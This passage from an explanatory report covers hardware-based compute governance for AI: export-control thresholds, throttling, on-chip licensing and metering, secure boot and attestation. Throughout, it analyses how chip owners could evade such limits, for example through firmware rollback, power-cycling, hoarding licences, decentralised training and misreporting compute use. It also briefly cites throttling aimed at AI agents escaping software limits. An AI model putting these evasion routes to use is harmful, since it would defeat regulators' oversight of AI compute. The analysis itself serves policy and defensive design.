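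The export rules seem to have restricted DeepSeek more through the number of chips. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". At the same speed per chip, the full network could have performed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the 54 days of the main run, three times the EU's threshold.

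The delay from slow links is harder to hide when a model writes a single answer, because it must finish each token before starting the next. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 50 GB/s connections between machines, V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for one user. With a newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips at 900 GB/s in each direction, the theoretical maximum would be about 1,200. A slow network can therefore slow each answer, but an operator can still produce more answers at once by adding chips.

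### From link speed to arithmetic speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its test for restricted chips in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released V3. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The new thresholds no longer depended on link speed. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. Chinese companies could still use the chips they had already received.

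To stop buyers from replacing one fast chip with several small ones, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. If a maker cut the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 4,000 but the same density.

The 2023 rule sorted data-centre chips into two tiers:

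| Tier | A chip belongs to it if |
|---|---|
| Upper | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 5.92 |
| Lower | TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

BIS let exporters of lower-tier chips notify it in advance instead of applying for a full licence. A chip made from a quarter of an H100 would fall in the upper tier because of its performance density.

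Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below both tiers. Its peak speed of 148 trillion operations per second gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. On a chip the size of the H100, that gives a density of 2.9. At that density, the lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400, 32 points above the H20's. Its NVLink connections ran at the full 900 GB/s because the rule no longer limited them.

Fast links make it easier to combine slow chips. Measured by TPP, seven H20s can do slightly more arithmetic than one H100, and H20s can exchange data more than twice as fast as H800s. The density test doesn't prevent buyers from combining H20s, since each chip passes it separately. Ansari argues more generally that export controls assume buyers can be stopped from combining slower chips, but provide no way to stop them.

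Gaming chips are another source of computing power. The 2023 rule exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker didn't design or market them for data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming chips and connected them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms.

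TPP also leaves out memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model generates text. The H20's memory is faster than that of the original H100. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had begun requiring a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or link speed. A few months later, the government said it would grant licences for the H20.

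In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Before that, it presumed that it would refuse them. The 4,800 TPP threshold still determines which chips need a licence, but applications for much faster chips now have a realistic chance if the chips are within the new limits.

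The new limits leave room for products already on the market. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article from the data-centre company Introl, gives a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at 20,800. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20, and the ratio of their TPPs is about 6.7.

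The January rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test all or a sample of the chips in every shipment before export. The laboratory checks TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity against the exporter's application. Testing chips before the buyer has them is a sound way to verify a fixed speed. But if the maker set the speed with a driver or replaceable firmware, the test would show only the speed on that day.

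### Slowing a chip while it runs

A fixed speed applies to everything the owner does with a chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma and Forzani of Princeton University instead proposed controls that would leave an AI chip at full speed most of the time and slow it down in an emergency. They were mainly concerned with AI agents that might escape limits in ordinary software, so they looked for controls that a maker could build into the chip, out of reach of any program running on it.

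They tested the idea on a simulated A100 by restricting different parts of its memory system. The simulated chip ran typical language model calculations in two phases, first reading the user's prompt and then generating the answer one token at a time. They used the results to choose four controls. In the table, each control limits a resource to one-eighth of its normal level, except the delay control, which makes the chip wait eight times as long.

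| Control | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while generating | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller shared cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer delay in reaching the cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer responses from the cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Less access to each block's local memory | 63% | 17% | 0 |

(The cache is fast memory on the chip that all its processing blocks share. A flip-flop is a small circuit that stores one bit.)

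An 80% loss means the same work takes five times as long. The added circuits would be tiny compared with the A100's roughly 54 billion transistors. The controls also act quickly. The slowest of the three that the researchers timed took about 80,000 clock cycles to settle, or roughly 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed.

At this setting, any control that slowed one phase by much more than half had only a weak effect on the other, so an enforcer would need at least two controls to slow both phases that much. Their effects don't simply multiply, because in most pairs the first control already caused the main delay and the second added less than it would have on its own.

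The controls are also a poor way to cap FLOP/s. They restrict memory but not the arithmetic units, so the chip's peak speed and TPP stay the same. Most of the six non-AI programs the researchers tested slowed much less than the language models. That helps anyone who wants to slow an AI model without disrupting other work, but it means the limit depends on which program is running.

Ma and Forzani argue that better software couldn't recover much of the lost speed, because their test programs already adjust to the available hardware. DeepSeek's experience is a reason to be cautious about that, since some of its savings came from changing the model's design and the schedule of the whole training run, which tests of individual calculations wouldn't capture. The Princeton experiments covered only the use of finished models, and nobody has built the controls into a real chip.

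The proposal also assumes that an attacker can't alter the hardware on the chip, even with physical access to it. The signal that triggers the slowdown must have the same protection, whether it comes from a detector on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. These assumptions are reasonable if the attacker is an AI agent that can only run software, but a well-equipped owner might be able to tamper with the chip or the signal.

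### Fast links within a group, slow links outside it

Slowing every link, as Nvidia did with the H800, affects small and large clusters alike. The "fixed set" proposal, which O'Gara and colleagues credit to Kulp and colleagues, would instead let an approved group of chips communicate at full speed but sharply limit their connection to everything else. A university could run a small cluster without slowdown, but an operator who bought many groups would have trouble joining them for one large training run.

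The maker would assemble the group and give each chip a list of the others it could communicate with. The chips would check for unauthorised changes, such as new firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they found one. The group needs a way to accept replacements, because chips in large clusters fail regularly.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a version with an adjustable limit. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip requesting a connection. It accepts connections only up to a set number, which a regulator or another trusted party can change. Encrypting the traffic between chips would help enforce the limit, since a chip without the right key couldn't read the data. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its connection to the main processor, but the NVLink connections would probably need their own.

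Suppose the connection outside a group of chips is limited to 1 GB/s, and two groups are training copies of a model with 100 billion parameters on different data. To combine what they have learned, the groups have to exchange updates. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves 200 GB and takes 200 seconds. If a training step otherwise takes 10 seconds, exchanging updates after every step raises that to 210 seconds, so training takes 21 times as long.

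The limit has to apply to the group as a whole. If each of 256 chips had its own 1 GB/s connection, they could split the updates and send all 200 GB in less than a second. The group's main processors need a limit too, because chips can pass data through them instead of using their direct links.

The more serious problem is that groups don't have to exchange updates after every step. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, the same 200 seconds averages 0.4 seconds per step. Each step then takes 10.4 seconds, so the 1 GB/s limit slows training by only 4%. The groups could avoid that delay by continuing to train while the data is in transit, much as DeepSeek did inside its cluster.

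An enforcer could respond by lowering the limit. At 40 megabytes per second, an exchange would take 5,000 seconds, as long as the 500 steps. But the groups could still exchange updates while running the steps, or compress the updates. The lower limit would also slow down legitimate users, who would need 83 minutes to load the 200 GB model into their group.

Making the groups smaller might work better. In the simplest form of this training, each group must hold a complete copy of the model and its training data structures, which typically take about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters then needs 1,600 GB. A group of 16 H100s has only 1,280 GB of memory, so it couldn't train the model this way, while a group of 256 would have more than enough. Operators could still divide a model among groups, but that would bring back much of the traffic that the limit is meant to obstruct.

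### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers demonstrated DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips exchange updates every 500 steps. Each group trains its own copy of the model between exchanges. The groups then average their changes, update the shared model and start again from the result. The main risk is that the copies drift apart, so the final model learns less from the same amount of computation.

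Developers have since used related methods over ordinary internet connections. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. The run used up to 112 H100s at a time on three continents, with an exchange every 100 steps. In 2026, Covenant-72B's developers reported training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which they described as the largest run of its kind.

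By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10^23. The second figure is about an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's main run and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. These runs don't show that the method works as well for the largest models. But a run like Covenant-72B's would need a little over twice as much computation to pass the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, so an enforcer can't count on slow links alone to keep training below that ceiling.

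Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, needs even less communication. Much of the computing goes into generating the answers, which separate machines can do independently. They only need to send back text and occasionally download the updated model. In 2025, Prime Intellect used scattered machines to improve INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in this way.

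O'Gara and colleagues expect that improvements in decentralised training will weaken limits on cluster size more than they weaken licences for individual chips. A chip that needs permission to operate still needs it when working alone.

### More chips or more time

In the formula C = N × L × H × U, fixing chip speed sets only H, the peak speed of one chip. This doesn't cap C, because the operator can make up for a low H by using more chips (N) or running them longer (L). At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The same work would take 1,000 H20s about 195 days, but about 6,700 H20s could finish it in 29. The H20s would use nearly four times as much electricity, which would make the run more expensive.

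A fixed set has the same gap, because it limits how many chips can work closely together but not how many groups an operator owns or how long they run. One group of 256 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under four months with almost no outside connection. An operator can also divide the work of running a finished model among groups as easily as among clouds.

To limit the number of chips, an enforcer has to control sales or ownership. The January 2026 rule does this by capping total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could seek licences for up to 500,000. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP about every 14 hours for as long as they lasted. Limiting the total computation would require measuring the chips' use as well as capping their speed.

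## Metering total use on the chip and requiring a licence

A chip can cap its total computation by counting its work and stopping at a set amount. In the main proposal, called offline licensing, a regulator or other issuer sends the chip's owner a usage licence, a signed message that allows one chip a stated amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance as it runs, and stops when nothing is left, until the owner loads another licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can load the licence from a storage device.

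Two reports in January 2024 set out the idea, one by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, and the other by Aarne, Fist and Withers. O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments might license chips if the risks from AI grow, or when dealing with buyers they trust less.

Some versions slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip without a valid licence falls back to 1% of its normal performance. That would make a stolen chip nearly worthless, but a strict cap requires the chip to stop, because an owner of many slowed chips could still do a lot of computation. A company with 100,000 unlicensed H100s would have the equivalent of 1,000 at full speed, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

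### A licence check in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it has already sold. Each licence is a small file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the regular pulses that synchronise a chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

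The chip then works as follows:

1. When it starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the firmware is not older than a minimum version. Otherwise the owner could load firmware without the licence check.
2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory. The chip's identity must match, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the signature must be valid.
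3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the chip records the licence number in protected memory and then adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

In step 4, the chip must record the number before it grants the allowance. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power between the two actions and use the same licence again.

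Storing only the highest licence number saves memory, but the owner then has to use licences in order. A chip that has accepted number 8 can never use number 7. Memory is scarce because the safest place to store the number is in fuses, which nobody can reset, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse and the chip had 100 left, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. Petrie accepts larger licences in exchange for the protection fuses give.

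Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 running at a typical speed of 1.8 billion cycles a second would use them up in about six and a half days.

When the chip loses power, it also loses the rest of its current licence. This is harsh on an owner whose server crashes on the first day, but nobody gains by resetting the meter to zero. To preserve the remainder safely through a shutdown, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but the owner couldn't.

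Petrie lists the features that a chip needs for this design:

| Feature | Purpose | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware, with protection against going back to old versions | Keeps the licence check in place | High |
| Permanent memory that an attacker can't easily modify | Stores the chip's identity and the highest licence number used | High |
| Attestation of the firmware version and licence use | Shows the regulator that the owner has updated the chip and is using its licences | Medium |
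| More than one meter | Exposes tampering when the readings disagree | Medium |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof construction | Reveals or blocks physical attacks | Medium |

A chip without protected memory could still use licences. Each time it started, it would generate a request containing a random number, and the regulator would sign a licence for that request only. An old licence wouldn't work because its number wouldn't match. But every restart would require an exchange with the regulator.

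Petrie infers from Nvidia's description of the H100's start-up checks that the chip already has both features rated "high". The description doesn't give the amount of free space in the protected memory, so it is uncertain how many licences an H100 could record.

### Days, clock cycles or operations

An issuer could state a month's allowance for an H100 in three ways. All three permit the same amount of work if the chip runs at its 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, but different amounts otherwise.

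| Allowance | Work at 40% of the 16-bit peak | How long it lasts at 40% | Most work possible in 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 30 days | 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 4.7 × 10^15 clock cycles | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 30 days of running | 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 75 days | 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP |

Only the licence in FLOP fixes the amount of arithmetic. With the other two, the issuer has to guess how hard the owner will run the chip and in which number format, as when converting a FLOP limit into chip-days. Counting operations removes the guess, as long as the meter counts every operation in every format.

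A licence that expires on a date runs out even if the chip is unused, and it requires a clock that the owner can't set back. A licence for a fixed number of clock cycles doesn't depend on the date. It also still limits total work if the owner raises the chip's clock speed, because the chip uses up its cycles sooner, while a 30-day licence would permit more work.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and a chip usually has several clocks to compare. Cycles also track time in use, which is simple to regulate, and the design only had to switch chips on or off.

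If licences are measured in cycles or FLOP, an owner can save them up by leaving chips idle, then keep computing after the issuer stops granting new ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests usage reports as a remedy. The issuer would grant a new licence only after seeing evidence that the chip had used the old one.

Even without hoarding, owners can use up the licences they already hold after the issuer stops granting new ones. If 1,000 H100s have just received three months' allowance, they can still perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. This overshoot is three times the total at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. Daily licences reduce it to about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, but they are more work for everyone, especially at data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security. For those data centres,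 Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in one direction only, so licences can be delivered without letting any data out.

### Three places for the meter

The cheapest meter uses performance counters that chips already have. According to Ansari, the H100's counters track FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. A chipmaker would have to add logic that compares a counter with the maximum in the licence. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner, though good enough for domestic rules that cloud providers are willing to follow.

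*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design, called FlexHEG, that puts the meter in a separate "guarantee processor". A tamper-proof enclosure holds this processor and the AI chip together. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that goes in or out. One guarantee processor might also serve several chips in a shared enclosure. Besides simply stopping the chip, it could require extra safeguards for any model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP.

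The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the AI chip, and its designers can publish the design for others to inspect. A third party might add it to an existing machine. Petrie and Aarne prefer to replace or reprogram the network card, which already carries the traffic between servers. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own.

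However, the guarantee processor does not perform the AI chip's arithmetic, so it must measure or estimate how many operations the chip has done. It could read the chip's performance counters, inspect the instructions sent to the chip, or estimate from power use. It could then check the result by repeating a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the guarantee processor fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 processing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the H100's successor. Ansari adds that the enclosure is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published a figure for how much performance drops when all of a chip's traffic passes through the guarantee processor.

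Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, takes the opposite approach and spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the AI chip itself. Each one controls a minor but essential job, such as an addition or the routing of data, and has its own meter:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the issuer, usually through the chip's owner.
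3. The issuer signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job, and the chip's results become faulty.

The blocks don't need to remember old licences because each random number is new. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each would use about 3.7 trillion licences in five years if each block took two a day. If the random numbers are 128 bits long, the chance that a new one matches any of the earlier ones is about 1 in 10^26.

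A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and Petrie puts a complete block at under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then use about 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Communication is a more awkward problem, because each round of licensing sends about 10 kilobytes of random numbers out of the data centre, and an owner could worry that secrets might leave with them.

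The security blocks are better at switching a chip off than at measuring its work. Each block counts only its own operations, so a block that routes data counts something different from one that adds numbers. If every block received the same allowance, the busiest would run out first and spoil the chip's results, so the total FLOP allowed would depend on the program. An issuer who wants a FLOP ceiling would have to work out how each kind of block's count relates to FLOP, or pair the blocks with another meter.

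| Meter | New hardware | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Little or none | FLOP and other activity on one chip | Firmware can reach the counters |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor and an enclosure | FLOP, across many chips if they cooperate | One enclosure protects everything |
| Security blocks | Up to about 0.5% of the chip | Operations through each block | No direct FLOP total |

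Ansari suggests using performance counters for domestic rules in the near term and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements, where the parties trust each other less.

### From single licences to a training limit

A licence caps one chip, but the limits in the proposed treaties apply to a training run, which may use thousands. An H100 running at its peak for 30 days performs

10^15 FLOP/s × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP

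About 390 chips with such licences could therefore reach 10^24 FLOP together while each stayed within its own allowance. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 960 chips. If the licences counted days or cycles, fewer than 200 chips running 8-bit arithmetic at full speed would be enough.

The issuer can keep each of an operator's training runs below 10^24 FLOP by adding up the licences it grants that operator and keeping the total below that limit. Chips can't do more than their licences permit, so the operator's actual compute can't exceed the total. The total overstates actual use whenever a chip loses part of an allowance in a shutdown.

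The metered total also includes everything else the operator does. A company with 10,000 H100s running at full speed would use up an allowance of 10^24 operations in 28 hours, even if it only answered customers' questions. To keep such a company in business, the licence issuer has to grant far more than 10^24 and then find out how much of it went into each model.

A regulator could ask the company how it uses its computing, but a false answer would be hard to catch. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing to run finished models and 20% for training, when it is using the whole data centre for one training run. The developer could also describe successive stages of one run as several unrelated projects.

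To add up a user's licences, the issuer must also know who is using each chip. Licences are issued for chips, not companies, so a group with three subsidiaries could apply under three names, much as a cloud customer can open several accounts.

### Counting joint work once

Petrie and Aarne propose that the chips themselves track the total compute used in each training run. In their FlexHEG design, an "interlock" inspects all data entering or leaving a chip. The interlocks attach a record of past computation to the data, so the count continues when the work moves to another chip.

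A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B with the total attached. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

The remedy is to keep a separate figure for every chip:

1. Before a run, the operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
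2. When a chip sends data, its interlock attaches a log of all the sessions that contributed to the data, with the FLOP count of each.
3. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
4. The sum of the counts in the log is the total for the run so far.

In the example, A's log ends up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that the chips already exchange.

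During a long transmission, a chip might keep calculating after it has sent the log and include the new results in the rest of the data. The interlock therefore adds a margin to the count in advance and cuts off the transmission if the chip exceeds that margin. Software that reserves money before sending a request to a language model works similarly.

The log includes all work that could have influenced the data, which differs slightly from what the law counts. If a chip spends a week on something unrelated and then joins a training run without a restart, the log includes that week too. Petrie and Aarne also point out that the log could omit work on results that a chip never sends. The European Commission's guidelines count discarded training samples, but the log would leave a sample out if the chip that generated it sent nothing to other chips.

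### Restarting under a new count

An operator could save a half-trained model, restart the chips to clear their counts, and load the model again as if it were ordinary outside data. To prevent this, the interlocks need a rule for data from outside the cluster.

An auditor could inspect training data in advance and publish its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The interlocks would record the hash of everything they let in, and anyone could later check those hashes against the ones the auditor published. Small amounts of other data could enter without explanation, as long as the interlocks recorded how much.

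Without an auditor, the scheme could impose a delay before outside data can be loaded. Petrie and Aarne consider a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay before anyone can load a saved model. They calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would require ten restarts and at least 30 months. Ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the minimum is closer to 27 months plus training time, which would still be a serious obstacle.

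The delay slows the operator but does not cap total use, because an operator willing to wait can keep adding 10^26 FLOP at a time.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop an operator from running two clusters side by side as one. That seems optimistic for DiLoCo and similar training methods, because with 500 ten-second steps between exchanges, a 10-second delay slows training by only 0.2%. The limit on unexplained data would be a better defence against these methods, since each exchange carries an update to the whole model.

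### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold processors that combine a usage meter with a licence check. In 2021 it announced a programme, later named Intel On Demand, that let owners of certain Xeon server processors pay to switch on features already built into the chip. According to TechSpot, customers could make a single payment or choose a metered plan.

The Linux kernel documentation (2022) explains that an owner loads a key certificate and then an activation file, which the On Demand hardware in the processor validates before changing the processor's configuration. The feature becomes fully active after a complete restart.

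The metering format that Intel (2022) documented counts time. The processor keeps one running count of how long it has been powered on and another for each metered feature, normally in seconds. It can also sign a fingerprint of the memory that holds these counts, so someone elsewhere can check a reported figure.

On Demand therefore had a counter and attestation, and it kept features locked until the maker gave permission. But the counter was used for billing, so a customer on the metered plan paid more for using a feature longer, whereas an offline licence would stop the chip. The locked features were also optional, such as circuits that speed up encryption, and the processor worked without them.

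Intel appears to have ended the programme. It archived the public code repository on 10 November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that it also removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have On Demand. Both outlets infer that the programme has ended from the missing software and documents, not from an Intel announcement.

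Customers had objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the programme ever became popular. The engineering evidently worked well enough to sell, so On Demand is a fair precedent for building a metered licence into a processor, though it gives little reason to expect buyers to welcome one. Ansari's paper of April 2026 still repeats RAND's comparison of offline licensing with On Demand as a "commercially viable" product, although Intel had archived the code five months earlier.

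### How soon a metered chip could exist

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The hardware off-switch gets the same rating. Ansari also cites a review in which Barnett and colleagues found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail from outside. These measurements could help estimate how much work the chip has done, but a licensed chip needs a gate as well as a counter. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) write that hardware mechanisms "now prototype" the enforcement of compute budgets, but their paper contributes a mathematical model, in which the people affected by an AI agent vote with contributions on how much computing it gets. The model relies on earlier proposals for the signed licence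 that would enforce the result.

Published estimates of the time needed vary mainly with how much of the chip has to change:

| Approach | Development | Until it is widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update (Petrie, 2024) | 3 months for a demonstration, 6 for a sturdier version | Within a year, in the best case |
| Added to existing machines (Petrie and Aarne) | 2 to 4 years to deployment, if it fits easily | No separate estimate |
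| Built into new chips (Petrie and Aarne) | 1 to 4 years | A further 2.7 to 3.9 years |
| Built into new chips (Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari) | 18 months to 4 years | A further 4 years |

The two estimates put the total time for meters built into new chips at 3.7 to 7.9 years and 5.5 to 8 years. If the leading chipmakers started at the end of 2026, metered chips would become the norm between about 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Otherwise, those data centres will contain chips without meters, which a licence can't limit.

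The second stage is long because old chips lose their importance slowly. Petrie and Aarne's figure, based on data from the research group Epoch AI, is the length of time the previous generation stays useful for training the most advanced models. If growth in computing power slows, the old chips will stay useful for longer. They will still run smaller models once they are no longer useful for this training.

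A firmware update avoids most of this wait because it can reach chips already in use. Petrie's best case of one year dates from 2024 and assumes that the chipmaker does the work, because only the chipmaker can sign the firmware. Owners would also have to install an update that lets a regulator switch off their chips. Petrie suggests that governments require installation by law where they can, or make it a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips.

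## Judging whether a chip-level limit withstands its owner

Ordinary software can't reach a well-protected meter or licence check inside a chip, but the owner has the chip and can cut the power, load other firmware, open the server or send the chip to a laboratory. Whether the limit holds depends on which of these the maker prepared for.

Suppose a chipmaker gives H100 owners a firmware update with a licence check and tells a regulator that no chip can now exceed its allowance. The regulator can test the claim with six questions:

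| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the chip store the count? | In memory that only the meter can write to | In a counter that users can reset |
| Who can sign firmware? | Only the maker, with a well-guarded key | Anyone with root access |
| Can the owner reinstall old firmware? | No, the chip rejects withdrawn versions | Yes, if it has a valid signature |
| What happens when power or contact is lost? | The count survives, and the chip stops when its licence runs out | The chip restarts with a full allowance or keeps running |
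| Does one broken chip expose the others? | No, each has its own key or holds no secret | Yes, they share a key |
| What does a break cost per chip? | More than the extra computing is worth | Less |

The regulator should also ask which attacks the maker considered. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of security for AI that runs outside data centres, recommends that a claim of protection state which physical attacks the maker tested, which it mitigated and which it excluded. The label "tamper-resistant" is of little use without that list, because O'Gara and colleagues define it as raising the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all.

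### Where the count is stored

The H100 already counts its operations, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset such performance counters. A licence check that relied on them would fail the first question unless the maker blocked the reset.

Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that hides a customer's code and data from the company running the server. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), this mode disables the performance counters when fully on, because they could reveal what a program is doing. Those counters are the easiest way to meter compute, so an enforcer who wanted to use them with the mode fully on would need Nvidia to change the design.

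The count also has to survive a loss of power. Flash memory keeps its contents, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip can't update it after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour. An owner could then repeatedly run the chip for 59 minutes and cut the power, and none of that work would be counted.

One remedy is a capacitor that stores enough charge for the chip to save the count when the power fails. Alternatively, the chip can add a full hour to the count every time it starts. The owner then gains nothing by restarting it, but an honest owner loses up to an hour's allowance after each crash.

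An owner can shield a chip from any stop signal, so Petrie designed the security blocks to work only while they hold recent approval. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that engineers can repair a network fault before the licences expire and the data centre shuts down.

### Secure start and old firmware

Many chips check their own firmware when they start, a process called secure boot. On Nvidia's recent AI chips, it works roughly like this:

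1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a key into the chip's fuses, which gives the chip an identity that its owner can't rewrite.
2. When the power comes on, a small trusted part of the chip, the "root of trust", checks that identity and the firmware.
3. The chip loads the firmware only if Nvidia signed it.
4. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset.

The chip also needs rollback protection, because otherwise its owner could avoid our hypothetical licence check by installing older firmware that Nvidia signed before the check was added. The chip could enforce a minimum version, as in Petrie's firmware design, or refuse any version on a list of withdrawn ones.

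Nvidia added these defences in stages. Nertney (2023) reports in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the V100 could authenticate its firmware, and that machines with the later Ampere chips added a separate controller to check whether the firmware was still valid. Nvidia now lists software rollback among the attacks that its confidential mode is meant to stop. But the maker has to withdraw every version that lacks the licence check, and a chip that has never received the update may still accept a withdrawn version.

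The limit also depends on keeping the maker's signing key and the issuer's licensing key secret, because a thief with either could unlock many chips. Petrie suggests using a different licensing key for each batch of chips. If a million chips were split into 100 equal batches, one stolen licensing key would still unlock 10,000 chips.

Outsiders can verify only part of Nvidia's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how the protection works from scattered and incomplete information. The researchers could modify and test one open-source component, part of the driver, but had to speculate about some of the others. An independent assessor would therefore find it hard to examine the whole mechanism, as Anderson requires.

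### What attestation proves

Secure boot protects the chip, and attestation gives a distant regulator evidence of whether it worked. The regulator sends a random number, and the chip returns it with measurements of its firmware and settings, all signed with the chip's secret key. The regulator then compares the measurements with approved values. A licence issuer could refuse new allowances to any chip that fails.

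A chip can fail attestation without having been tampered with. Nvidia explains in an advisory that some H100-generation chips can fail after a legitimate repair that permanently turns off a faulty memory channel, because older drivers don't recognise the change. A regulator would need a way to tell such a repair from an attack before penalising the owner.

A genuine report can also be misleading about which machine is doing the work. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client could verify a legitimate server but then send its data to a compromised one. None of the seven safeguards the researchers tested prevented this. An internet standards group is adding formal verification, a mathematical check of the protocol, to its work.

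A compute regulator needs to know that a usage report comes from the chip doing the training. A registry of each chip's public key would help, because every registered chip would have to sign its own reports. Chips missing from the registry would still not be counted.

### What the makers of TEEs promise

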